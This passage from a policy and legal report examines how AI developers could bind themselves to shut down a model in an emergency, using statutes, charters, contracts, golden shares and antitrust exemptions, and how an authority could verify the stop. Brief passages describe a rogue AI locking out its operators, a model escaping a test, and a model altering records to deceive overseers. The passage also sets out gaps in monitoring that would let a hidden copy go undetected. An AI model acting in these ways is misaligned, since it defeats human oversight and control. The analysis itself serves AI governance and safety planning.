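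Article 93 also provides a way to turn a developer's advance commitments into legal obligations. Before requesting a measure, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider of a high-risk model. If the provider offers commitments that would reduce the risk, the Commission may make them binding by formal decision and close the matter. A developer could use this dialogue to offer its own handover procedure. Once the Commission made the procedure binding, the developer could no longer drop it by publishing a new version of its policy.

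### Emergency measures in China

Chinese regulators get their broad powers over AI services from several general rules, not from a law on AI emergencies. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. The measures apply to services for the public in China, so they do not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

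China's Cybersecurity Law lets authorities temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area to deal with a major threat to public security, if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. Such a restriction could cut off a data centre and everyone else in the area. Since November 2025, China has also required network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, so more specific rules may follow.

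China's reporting deadlines are worth copying, but its powers would be a poor model for a commitment because the triggers are vague and a company is unlikely to get a court to overrule the authorities. American critics of kill switches worry about giving their own officials similar discretion.

### What the critics fear

Frazier and Lisa Klaassen object that calls for kill switches are too vague. The AI Kill Switch Act partly answers this objection by naming an official and a list of actions. Their complaint about when a shutdown would be justified is still fair, because the Act's definition of loss of control could fit both a catastrophe and a minor fault.

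In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), Frazier adds that fear of catastrophe may make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before an emergency exists. Public opinion could encourage them. His article with Klaassen cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. The sponsors partly avoided this problem by requiring that an incident occur first. California's cap on self-improving systems is more vulnerable to it because the cap is meant to apply before anything has gone wrong.

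The disagreement depends partly on how quickly an AI emergency would develop. Officials could wait for a clear incident if they usually had days between the first damage and a catastrophe, but waiting for ten deaths would be reckless if they had only hours. Nobody has good evidence on this yet, which is a reason to allow short, mild measures on weak evidence and to require much stronger evidence for a long shutdown.

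Other critics think a kill switch would itself be dangerous. An opinion article in CyberScoop compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip from the 1990s that would have let the US government read private communications. The article argues that a built-in way to shut down AI systems could create new weaknesses across digital infrastructure. It recommends compulsory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability instead.

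The comparison is only partly convincing. The bill would leave the switch with the developer rather than give the government a key. But an attacker who took over the switch could turn off a model that hospitals or banks relied on, so developers would have to protect the switch as carefully as the model weights. Red-teaming and liability do not stop a system that has already escaped.

In the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), the lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen object that the idea of a kill switch comes from science fiction. They describe a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A switch inside those servers would be useless by then. Colgan and colleagues take the same possibility seriously and set out a series of responses, from monitoring and cutting off credentials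 to disconnecting a data centre from the electricity grid, with a reason why each might fail. They conclude instead that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

The sponsors' best reply is that the government has already shut down a frontier model without a suitable law. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to use export law "awkwardly". Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) draws a similar point from Rozenshtein's essay on the June order, that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for using it. Without the bill, developers would still face government shutdowns, under laws with even fewer limits. This is a good argument for having a statute, but it doesn't excuse the gaps in this one. The bill also wouldn't repeal the older powers, so officials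 could still choose whichever law was most convenient.

### Whether a statute would replace commitments

A good statute would require every large developer to obey a lawful shutdown order, so the promise to obey in a voluntary commitment would add little. The statute would also bind developers that refused to sign a commitment, and no company would fall behind its competitors by being the only one bound. Legislators should therefore not accept voluntary commitments as a reason to give up on a law.

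Officials would still depend on developers to act quickly. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had carried out an order. A developer could promise to suspend a model within an hour of a call from a named official, even while the Secretary was still consulting other departments. Federal rules could eventually set similar deadlines, but a developer knows what its own systems can do and could start rehearsing now.

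Officials would need information even more. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that before giving an order, officials have to know where an incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A model may run on a cloud company's or a customer's machines, which the developer may not control. A statute can require a report after an incident, but in the first hour officials need a current list of the model's copies and the people to contact, which only the developer can prepare.

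A commitment can also cover actions that a statute omits. A developer could agree to suspend training, to include unreleased models, and to treat a model's escape from a test as an emergency. It could also agree to pause when testers find a dangerous capability, before any incident. These promises would be most valuable in the United States, where the federal bill is weakest on these points. They could also take effect immediately, while Congress may need years to agree on a law.

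Laws and developer commitments would work best together. A statute could set minimum requirements for every developer, and a regulator could make a developer's more specific commitments binding, as the European Commission can under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. Until US officials have that power, a US developer that wants others to rely on its commitment will have to make it enforceable another way.

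## What a company can bind itself to in law

Under current law, a court would probably enforce an American AI developer's promise to hand over control if the promise is in the company's charter or in a contract with one of its shareholders. Finding a public body that may lawfully receive control is harder. No federal agency has a general power to stop a model, and a company can't give an agency that power by agreeing to obey it.

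### What directors may promise

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines much of what they can promise. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the directors manage a company or oversee its management, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Delaware's judges have long held that directors may delegate tasks but may not give up their own judgement on important matters. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court struck down a takeover defence at the company Quickturn because it would have limited the powers of a newly elected board for six months.

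A handover promise could run into the same rule. Suppose a developer's board agrees in 2027 to obey an outside panel, and in 2029 a new board thinks the panel has made a mistake. An investor could argue that the first board had no right to take the decision away from the second.

The developer would answer that companies routinely restrict their future boards. A loan agreement may forbid a company from selling a factory without the bank's consent, and courts treat this as ordinary business. This argument is fairly strong for a promise that covers named decisions for a few days after a defined trigger, but much weaker for an open-ended promise to do whatever an official asks.

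### The Moelis case and section 122(18)

The leading dispute about such promises involved an investment bank, Moelis & Company. Just before it went public in 2014, the bank agreed to seek the approval of its founder, Ken Moelis, for a long list of board decisions. A shareholder sued nearly nine years later. In February 2024 a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, held that much of the agreement was void because it left the board too little to decide.

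Many listed companies had similar agreements, and the state legislature amended the law within months to protect them. The amendment, section 122(18), took effect on 1 August 2024 but did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued under the old law (DLA Piper, 2026). In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling. It considered the terms at most voidable, meaning valid until somebody successfully challenges them, and found that the shareholder had waited too long (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, 2026).

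The court did not decide whether the agreement had broken section 141(a), according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*. So a developer that signs a handover contract outside the new section still can't be sure the contract is valid. But investors who know about the contract and do nothing for years may lose the right to object.

Section 122(18) removes most of the doubt about contracts between a company and its current or prospective shareholders, or people who own its shares through a broker or other intermediary. It allows the company to make these contracts "notwithstanding" section 141(a). The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) explains that the company can agree not to take certain actions, or to take them only with the consent of particular "persons or bodies". The directors decide what the company must receive in return, which need not be money.

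A contract under this section of the Delaware Code must be with a shareholder, which a regulator normally is not. But the list of people whose consent the contract may require is open-ended, which seems to allow an indirect route. A developer could promise a friendly shareholder that, after a trigger, it will not run a model without the consent of an independent panel. If the developer broke the promise, the shareholder could go to court.

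No court has ruled on a contract that commits an AI developer to hand control to an outside authority in an emergency. The company can promise only what it could lawfully have put in its charter, and the directors who sign the contract must still act in good faith and with care.

A developer could cite two other parts of section 122 in support of a contract with a public body. One lets a company do business that its board finds to be "in aid of governmental authority", and the other lets it join arrangements that involve "sharing or delegation of control". Neither overrides section 141(a) as the 2024 amendment does, so a developer should not rely on them alone.

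The charter is the safest place for the promise, because section 141(a) allows a charter to give the board's powers to someone else. Changing a charter normally takes a vote of the board and then a vote of the shareholders, which makes the promise slower to adopt and harder to abandon.

### How public benefit status changes directors' duties

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to increase its long-term value for shareholders. They can usually justify safety measures on that basis, because a catastrophe would be bad for business. Google's parent, Alphabet, is such a company, and its directors could defend a promise to hand over control in an emergency the same way.

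Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Directors who weigh these interests meet their duties if they are well informed and have no personal stake in the decision, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it.

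MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, accepted a rescue that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Directors of an ordinary company would have had to seek the best price for handing over control of the company, but in July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that MPower's directors had no such duty and dismissed the claims against them (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). If directors of a public benefit corporation can defend transferring control permanently, they can probably defend giving an outside authority one decision about one model for a week.

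The same protection covers directors who decide against a handover. If a board concluded after careful study that keeping a model running served the public better, a court would be unlikely to interfere. People harmed by the model could not sue under these provisions, because the Delaware Code limits such suits to shareholders. Public benefit status allows directors to promise a handover but does not require them to make or keep that promise.

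### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic (2026) completed its stock market listing on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Control of the company is divided among holders of different kinds of share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

- Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share and elects a majority of the directors.
- The seven co-founders jointly hold the only Class F share, with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.
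- Members of the public hold Class A shares, with the remaining 49.9%.
- Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares and vote on a few matters.

New investors can't block a handover promise that the founders and the board support, or protect one that the founders and the board later want to drop. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The founders' share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so control over the charter will eventually pass to other people.

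The Trust is an obvious partner for a contract under section 122(18), since it is a shareholder with no financial interest in the company. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and thinks the Trust is better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. The contract would be more secure if a second shareholder could also enforce it. Now that Anthropic is listed, an independent safety organisation could become a shareholder by buying a single share.

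Listing also makes it far easier to sue over how the directors balance their duties. In a private public benefit corporation, the people suing must own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed one, they need only 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, so 2% would have cost about $28 billion at the offering price. About 24,000 shares are now enough. An investor angry about an expensive shutdown could meet that threshold, as could one who thought the company had ignored a danger, but both would still face the strong protection for directors.

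The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI is not publicly listed and has ruled out listing in 2026. Its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company after the 2025 reorganisation. The Foundation could therefore sign and enforce a handover contract. Under OpenAI's terms with the two attorneys general, a public official would also be told about major changes to its governance, and Anthropic has no such arrangement.

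### Five legal forms, from weakest to strongest

| Form | Who can enforce it | How fast | Whether the company can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Consumer protection agencies, or investors whom it misled | Months or years | Yes, by announcing a new policy |
| Contract | The other party | Days for a temporary court order, months for a final ruling | Only if the terms allow it or the other party agrees |
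| Consent decree with a monitor | The public body that sued, through the judge | Days or weeks | Only if the judge agrees |
| Licence condition | The agency that grants the licence | Hours | Only by giving up the licensed activity |
| Special share with a veto | Whoever holds the share | At once on paper, or days if the holder has to go to court | Only if the holder agrees |

A public statement has slightly more force once a company is listed on a stock exchange, because investors can sue if the company knowingly misled them about its safety practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against companies that deceive consumers. These actions punish a company for lying, but they rarely stop it from changing its mind, and none would shut down a model during an emergency.

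A contract can bind a party that badly wants to get out of it. In July 2022 Elon Musk tried to abandon his $44 billion purchase of Twitter. The company sued in the Court of Chancery, which arranged an early trial, and Musk completed the purchase in October. Three and a half months is fast for litigation of that size but too slow for an AI emergency, so a developer's contract would have to make a temporary court order easy to obtain. It should also specify an order to stop as the main remedy, because courts usually award money for a broken contract, and an independent panel loses no money when a developer ignores it.

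The other party to a contract may also choose not to hold the company to it, especially if the two are close. In bankruptcy, a company can usually reject contracts it still has to perform, leaving the other party with a claim for money that may never be paid.

A consent decree is a settlement that a judge turns into a court order. A company that disobeys it is in contempt of court, and one that wants to change the terms has to show that the facts or the law have changed significantly. When Microsoft settled the US government's antitrust case in 2002, it accepted a committee of three technical experts who could work on its premises and read its source code. The arrangement lasted until 2011. A similar committee would suit an AI developer well, but a court can issue a decree only after somebody brings a genuine claim. A future break-in like the one at Hugging Face could lead to such a claim.

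Licences give an authority the fastest control. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a licensed reactor shut down immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. Congress has created no licence for frontier models, and President Trump expressly ruled one out in his June 2026 order on reviewing models before release.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

A golden share is a single share that lets its holder veto certain decisions, whatever the other shareholders want. The US government obtained one in June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. President Biden had blocked the purchase on national security grounds, but President Trump allowed it on condition that the company sign a security agreement and issue the share.

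The U.S. government holds a share in U.S. Steel that pays no dividends but gives it a veto over some company decisions. U.S. Steel needs consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, leave the United States, transfer jobs abroad, cut promised investment or close certain plants early. While Trump is president, he or a person he names holds the veto. After that, it passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The government can also appoint one director.

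In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel there. It reversed the decision that month after Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who later restricted Anthropic's models, warned that Trump would use the share's veto. The dispute took days, involved no judge, and concerned jobs at one plant more than any obvious threat to national security. A developer that gave an official a similar veto should expect the official to use it for every purpose the wording allows.

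A veto stops a company from doing something new, but in an AI emergency the dangerous model may already be running. The charter would have to provide that, once the trigger occurs, the company loses its authority to run the model unless the veto holder consents. Even then, the holder could only forbid the company from running the model, and the company's engineers would still have to shut it down.

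The government had leverage over Nippon Steel because presidents can block foreign takeovers. It has no equivalent leverage over an American developer that isn't for sale. A developer could voluntarily give the government a golden share, but it would do better to give the share to an independent trust with a narrow purpose. Anthropic's Class T share shows that a company can write an unusual share into its charter and still sell stock to the public.

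### What the government may accept

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. If Anthropic signed a contract promising to obey the Energy Department's orders about its models, the department would still have no legal basis for giving them. Even the agencies that seem most suitable lack the necessary powers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can issue emergency directives to civilian federal agencies but not to private companies. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, can examine models when developers agree, but cannot order anyone to withdraw one.

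Agencies may also spend only what Congress has provided for the purpose, and they generally may not accept free labour. The ban on free labour has an exception for emergencies that threaten life or property, so a developer could probably lend the government its engineers then, but it could hardly staff a permanent control room.

A developer can get around part of this by asking an agency only for a finding and promising in a private contract to act on it. For example, the developer could promise a shareholder that it would stop a model if CAISI reported that the model had defeated its safeguards. CAISI would make the report within its existing role, without exercising any new power, and the shareholder could enforce the promise. But CAISI would have no duty to produce the report, or to do so quickly.

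An independent panel doesn't need a statute, but it does need money, technical staff and protection against lawsuits, since members who wrongly shut down a model could face very large claims. The developer can promise to cover those claims, though the panel would then depend on the company for legal protection as well as its budget.

The president has more power than an agency, but that power has limits. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to stop steel production and ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 2 June, 55 days after the order, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private property, even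 in wartime, and that Truman had it from neither.

Courts usually test a president's power to act using Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case. Under that test, the power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. President Truman's seizure of the steel mills fell into the weakest category because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes five years earlier and had decided against it. Congress has mostly been silent on AI shutdowns, so a president who ordered one without a statute would have uncertain authority.

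Officials would therefore look for a statute, as Lutnick did in June. They might use the Communications Act of 1934, which lets a president close or take over facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. No court has decided whether a data centre running an AI model is such a facility. The AI Kill Switch Act would give officials a clearer legal basis but would also limit them, because a president who ignored its conditions would be acting in Jackson's weakest category.

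A developer's consent removes only some of these legal obstacles. Truman took the steel mills against their owners' will, whereas a company that has agreed to a handover can't complain of a seizure. But consent doesn't provide a budget or create a legal duty to act, and it doesn't bind customers or cloud companies that never agreed. Consent works best where the developer carries out the order itself.

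### When rivals promise together

Developers would rather stop together than alone, but US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They say an agreement to slow down reduces what subscribers get for their money.

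The plaintiffs' main evidence is Amodei's public essay of 12 September, which called for a coordinated slowdown, and the public endorsements the other three companies' leaders gave it that day. They also cite the "Pacing the Frontier" statement from July. They may struggle to prove an agreement from this alone, since four executives can publicly express the same opinion without having promised one another anything. The companies would face greater legal risk if they went on to set joint limits.

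Developers could not defend the limits simply by saying they were for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule against engineers competing on price. Their professional society argued that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. A court might be more sympathetic to a narrow safety standard than to a ban on price competition, but developers should not count on it.

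The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). These concessions suggest a legally safer design, in which each developer promises on its own to stop a dangerous model and so makes no agreement with a rival. Several developers could each sign the same terms, written by an independent body, and still be fairly safe if none made its signature conditional on the others'.

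That last condition conflicts with what developers want. Under Anthropic's current policy, its promises to delay depend on competitors, and a firm will accept a longer pause more readily if its rivals do too. The antitrust risk therefore rises with the length of the pause. It is small when one company shuts down one model for a few days, but serious when every company pauses training because one of them has found something alarming.

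Amodei expected this problem and, in the essay, asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. He also proposed a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could talk without officials present. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work does not need to wait for a waiver. The Justice Department can tell companies by letter, in advance, whether it would challenge a plan, but the letter does not stop customers from suing, and customers who win receive three times their losses.

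### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Companies in a roughly similar position already have a legal defence under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which protects competitors that cooperate under a voluntary agreement for national defence. That term includes protecting critical infrastructure. Section 708 is in force and has no expiry date, unlike most of the Act, which Congress has to renew periodically. The section that defines national defence can expire, however, so a lapse in the rest of the Act could still cause disputes.

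An agreement goes through these steps:

1. The president, or a senior official with delegated authority, finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence.
2. The Attorney General consults the FTC and approves talks with the companies.
3. A government official chairs the meetings and keeps a record, and the antitrust authorities may attend.
4. The Attorney General finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably do the job.
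5. The official sponsoring the agreement approves it, and it can then run for up to five years.

A company that follows the agreement can use it as a defence in criminal and civil antitrust cases, unless it acted to restrain competition. Unlike in Amodei's proposal, officials run the process, so developers that distrust the current administration may not want to use it.

Shipping companies have long had such agreements to move military cargo. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's agreement for medical supplies during COVID-19 took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. Developers would need to finish theirs well before a crisis. Using the section to help companies stop an activity would also be new, since earlier agreements helped them supply more of something. The text seems broad enough to cover a coordinated shutdown during a cyberattack,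 but a long pause in training to let safety research catch up would be harder to fit.

### Customers who lose service

Most business customers have accepted terms that limit what they can claim when a service fails, often to a credit on the next bill. Large customers negotiate better terms. If a hospital group or a bank lost access to a model for two weeks, its lawyers would try to get around these limits.

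Contract law generally excuses a company that can't perform because of a government order. The excuse is weaker when the order comes from a private panel, or when an agency has only made a request. A customer could also argue that the developer caused the interruption by promising to obey. The June order covered only foreign nationals, so an American customer might have argued that no order had prevented Anthropic from serving that customer.

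The simplest remedy is to agree in advance, as the banks did with their stay protocol. Every customer contract would include a suspension clause that also covers the hours before a formal order. Section 708 also provides a defence against breach of contract claims when action taken under an approved agreement during an emergency was the main cause of the breach. The company must still do what it can to limit the damage.

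Neither remedy affects people who have no contract with the developer. A patient harmed because a hospital's software stopped working could sue both the hospital and the developer. Only a legislature can protect a company from such claims. It should hesitate to do so, because a developer with full immunity would have less reason to keep a backup running for essential users.

### Orders from two governments

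A developer can usually satisfy two orders to stop a model by following the stricter one, but it faces a conflict when one government orders a stop and another wants the model to continue. This could happen within the United States if a federal official used the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, as Hegseth considered doing, while California ordered a shutdown under the power it is considering. Federal law would normally prevail. Courts also will not enforce a contract that requires a company to break the law, so a private promise to stop would not be binding either.

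When two countries give a company conflicting orders, no higher law decides which one it must obey. European companies faced this problem in 2018, when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. The EU forbade them to comply with the sanctions, and the United States threatened to punish them if they didn't. American judges may take a foreign government's order into account, but they do not have to excuse a company that broke American law to follow it.

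AI developers are more likely to face conflicts over access. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and European officials may need to use the model to do so. By its terms, the June letter would have required Anthropic to get a US licence before giving them access. A developer that had promised to hand evidence or model weights to a foreign authority could run into the same obstacle during an emergency.

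A developer can avoid much of this by promising little more than to stop. It can promise to follow the strictest lawful stop order everywhere until the authorities have talked to one another. It should not promise to resume on anyone's instruction, or to send model weights abroad without first checking export law.

### What works now and what needs legislation

Anthropic or OpenAI could make a binding commitment within months. The company would promise the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the OpenAI Foundation, together with at least one more independent shareholder, to stop a model when an independent panel finds that a trigger has occurred. It would sign regardless of what its rivals did, and add a suspension clause to its customer contracts. It could later amend its charter and create a special share so that future directors and founders could not remove the promise by themselves. The commitment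 would still bind the company if it simply changed its mind, but it might not survive bankruptcy or a conflicting federal order, and nobody has tested it in court.

Giving a public agency the final decision, and the staff and money to make it well, requires legislation. Only Congress or a state legislature can require licenses for models, set a deadline for judges to review a shutdown, or bind developers that refuse to sign. Competitors that want to pause training together for months would need either a new antitrust exemption or a section 708 agreement, which no administration has yet offered them.

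## How an outside authority could check compliance

An outside authority could use an ordinary customer account to confirm within minutes that a developer had stopped offering a model to the public. The authority would need access to the company's records, staff and buildings to confirm that the developer had also stopped training the model or using it internally. No method available today can prove that nobody is running another copy of the model.

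A binding promise is of little use if nobody can tell when the developer has broken it. In negotiations with the US government in 2021 and 2022, TikTok offered to shut down its American service in certain cases and let officials decide when it could resume. The officials rejected the deal, largely because they doubted they could tell whether the company was complying.

### TikTok's draft security agreement

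By 2024 about 170 million people in the United States used the video app TikTok each month. US officials feared that China's government could make TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, hand over Americans' data or secretly influence which videos they saw. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind the American service. TikTok challenged the order in court, and in early 2021 the two sides paused the case to negotiate through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks.

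ByteDance submitted its last draft on 23 August 2022. It appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume I of II* (2024), a collection of documents from a later lawsuit, and has three main parts:

1. A separate US subsidiary would control Americans' data and the security of the service. The government would approve its three directors, who could have no ties to ByteDance.
2. Oracle, an American cloud company, would host the service, inspect its source code, review every update before release and report to the government. Other auditors would check the work of Oracle and the subsidiary.
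3. TikTok would have to cut off access to its US platform within three days if any of twelve listed events occurred. It could resume only with the government's written consent. If TikTok did not fully carry out the stop, the government could tell Oracle to do it.

In the third part, TikTok committed in advance to a handover, agreeing on the triggers, the deadline and who would decide when service resumed. Most of the triggers were easy to recognise, such as refusing to let Oracle see the code, releasing an update that Oracle had not reviewed or failing to pay for Oracle's work. Oracle would run the machines, so TikTok could not have kept the service going by ignoring an order. This fallback is also worth copying, and a cloud company that hosts an AI model could have the same role.

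TikTok put parts of the plan into effect without waiting for the government to sign, and said it had spent more than $2 billion on them.

### Why the government rejected the draft

In March 2023 officials told ByteDance that only a sale would resolve their concerns. David Newman, a senior official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, later explained the decision in a sworn declaration, which is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume II of II* (2024).

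The amount of code was one problem. ByteDance had told the government that TikTok's source code contained 2 billion lines, compared with about 50 million for Microsoft Windows. Oracle estimated that a review would take three years even if the code never changed, and ByteDance changed it regularly.

TikTok's expert, Christopher Simkins, who had represented the Justice Department on CFIUS, called the comparison misleading. The 2 billion lines covered everything on TikTok's servers as well as the app, and the iPhone version of the app had only 18.6 million. Under the draft, Oracle would have 180 days for its first review. It would scan the code automatically, compare borrowed open-source code with the public originals and read selected parts by hand. After that, it would only have to examine changes. The two estimates probably differ so much because Newman meant a review of every line, whereas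 Simkins described normal industry practice.

Newman's other main argument would hold even if Oracle could read every line of TikTok's code. TikTok's staff can promote a video by hand, which the company calls "heating". They would use the same feature whether they wanted to sell advertising or please the Chinese government, so Newman wrote that TikTok's legitimate and illegitimate activities were "externally indistinguishable". Simkins replied that the US subsidiary would approve each promotion and that Oracle could audit the records. But it is much easier for an auditor to check that somebody approved a promotion than to find out why they wanted it.

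Officials also thought the power to stop the service was too narrow. For example, they could not have used it just because intelligence agencies had become worried about TikTok's algorithm, and TikTok could have contested each step. They also thought they were unlikely to learn of an imminent threat in time to use it.

Newman's declaration contrasts this with agreements the government does accept. If a Chinese company invests in a business near a military base, officials can require a fence, a guard who checks identity papers, and a logbook and camera at the entrance. An inspector can tell whether the business follows these rules without judging anyone's motives.

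An outside authority can check a complete stop of an AI model more easily than an order to run it only for safe purposes, as the June order to Anthropic showed. For a complete stop, the authority only has to check whether a given machine is running the model. A narrower order does less damage to customers, but the authority must also check what the model is being used for. In the first hours of an emergency, it may be better to order a complete stop and narrow the order later.

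### The court rulings on TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok sued, arguing that the draft agreement would have protected the country with less harm to free speech. On 6 December, three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024). They accepted that the agreement would have reduced the risk somewhat. But they treated whether it went far enough, and whether the government could monitor it, as judgements that a court could "neither fault nor second guess". They also warned that a government power to stop a major communications platform would raise its own free speech problems.

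The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, relying on the risk to Americans' data. A year later ByteDance moved TikTok's American service into a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%. Oracle invested in the venture and also became its security inspector, so it is less independent than an inspector with no stake.

An AI developer therefore has to persuade the authority to accept its inspection plan before an emergency, and should not expect a court to force a reluctant government to accept it. An American developer starts from a better position than ByteDance, because Chinese law could require ByteDance to cooperate secretly with Chinese authorities. Newman wrote that such agreements need a baseline of trust, and that the Pentagon makes them with companies that will comply to keep profitable government contracts.

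After a loss of control, however, the authority may be unable to trust the model. Officials feared that TikTok's American staff would give in to pressure from China, but an AI developer's staff could be honest and still pass on false information because the model had altered the records they relied on.

### What the authority needs to establish

After a complete stop order, an authority has to establish four things:

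1. Customers can no longer use the model.
2. The developer's own staff and AI agents no longer use it.
3. Nobody is training it or models derived from it.
4. No other copy is running.

The table lists the main kinds of evidence. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded, using a secret key built in by its manufacturer.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it misses | Does it exist today? |
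|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Who used the model and when | Use that avoids the logging system, and entries that someone has altered | Yes, but the developer keeps them |
| Cloud records | How many machines a customer rents, and where | What the machines are computing, and anything in the developer's own data centres | Yes, but the authority needs consent or a legal order to see them |
| Power and network readings | Whether a site is busy or nearly idle | Which model is running, and small sites | Meters exist, but reliable ways to identify an AI workload do not |
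| Chip-based attestation | Which software a particular chip has loaded | Chips that do not take part, and tampering by the owner | Partly, for a different purpose |
| Resident inspectors | Whether staff are carrying out the order | Distant sites, and systems that the inspectors do not understand | At nuclear plants and large banks, but no law requires them at AI developers |
| Staff reports | Deliberate concealment | Anything the staff do not know | Yes, with legal protection for some employees |

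### Customer access and internal use

Officials can check whether customers still have access by trying to use the model through the developer's website and every cloud company that sells it. A developer could also leave the model available under a different name. Officials can look for this by comparing a suspect model's answers with answers they collected from the original before the stop, though this method is less reliable if the developer has modified the model. Officials can't open an account on a customer's private system, such as the Pentagon's, so for those copies the authority needs a list of customers from the developer and confirmation from each of them.

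Internal use is harder to check and can matter more, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in. The developer's access logs are the obvious records to check, but they are much better evidence if each entry goes immediately to storage that neither the developer's staff nor its models can edit. US securities brokers already keep some of their records in a form that nobody can overwrite.

Even good logs are useful only if the inspector understands them. OpenAI's own staff misjudged an early warning before the break-in, and an inspector who knew the systems less well would probably have done no better.

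The authority could base resident inspectors at an AI developer so that they know its systems and staff before an emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this at American nuclear power plants, with at least two inspectors at each. The inspectors at an AI developer could watch engineers carry out a stop order and ask for a demonstration that the model no longer responds. The authority would have to recruit people whom the developers also want to hire, and rotate them often enough that they did not come to see the company's problems as their own.

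Reports from staff are most useful against a developer that is cheating. Many employees use a frontier model every day, so a company would struggle to keep using one in secret for long. California's Senate Bill 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. But a report may come weeks late, and staff can't report a copy of the model they don't know about.

The authority needs several kinds of evidence because a company has commercial reasons to keep a model running. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes RAND scientist Michael Vermeer as saying that incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is easy to build.

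### Training

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and uses a great deal of electricity. If the developer had promised to leave a whole site idle, low power meter readings would be strong evidence that it was doing so. If the developer were allowed to keep working on other models there, the site would stay busy and the readings would be much less informative.

Network readings might help to distinguish training from serving customers. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data in a regular rhythm, while chips that serve customers work more independently. But this difference is becoming less reliable. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding good results, and for most of that time the chips do the same work as when they serve customers.

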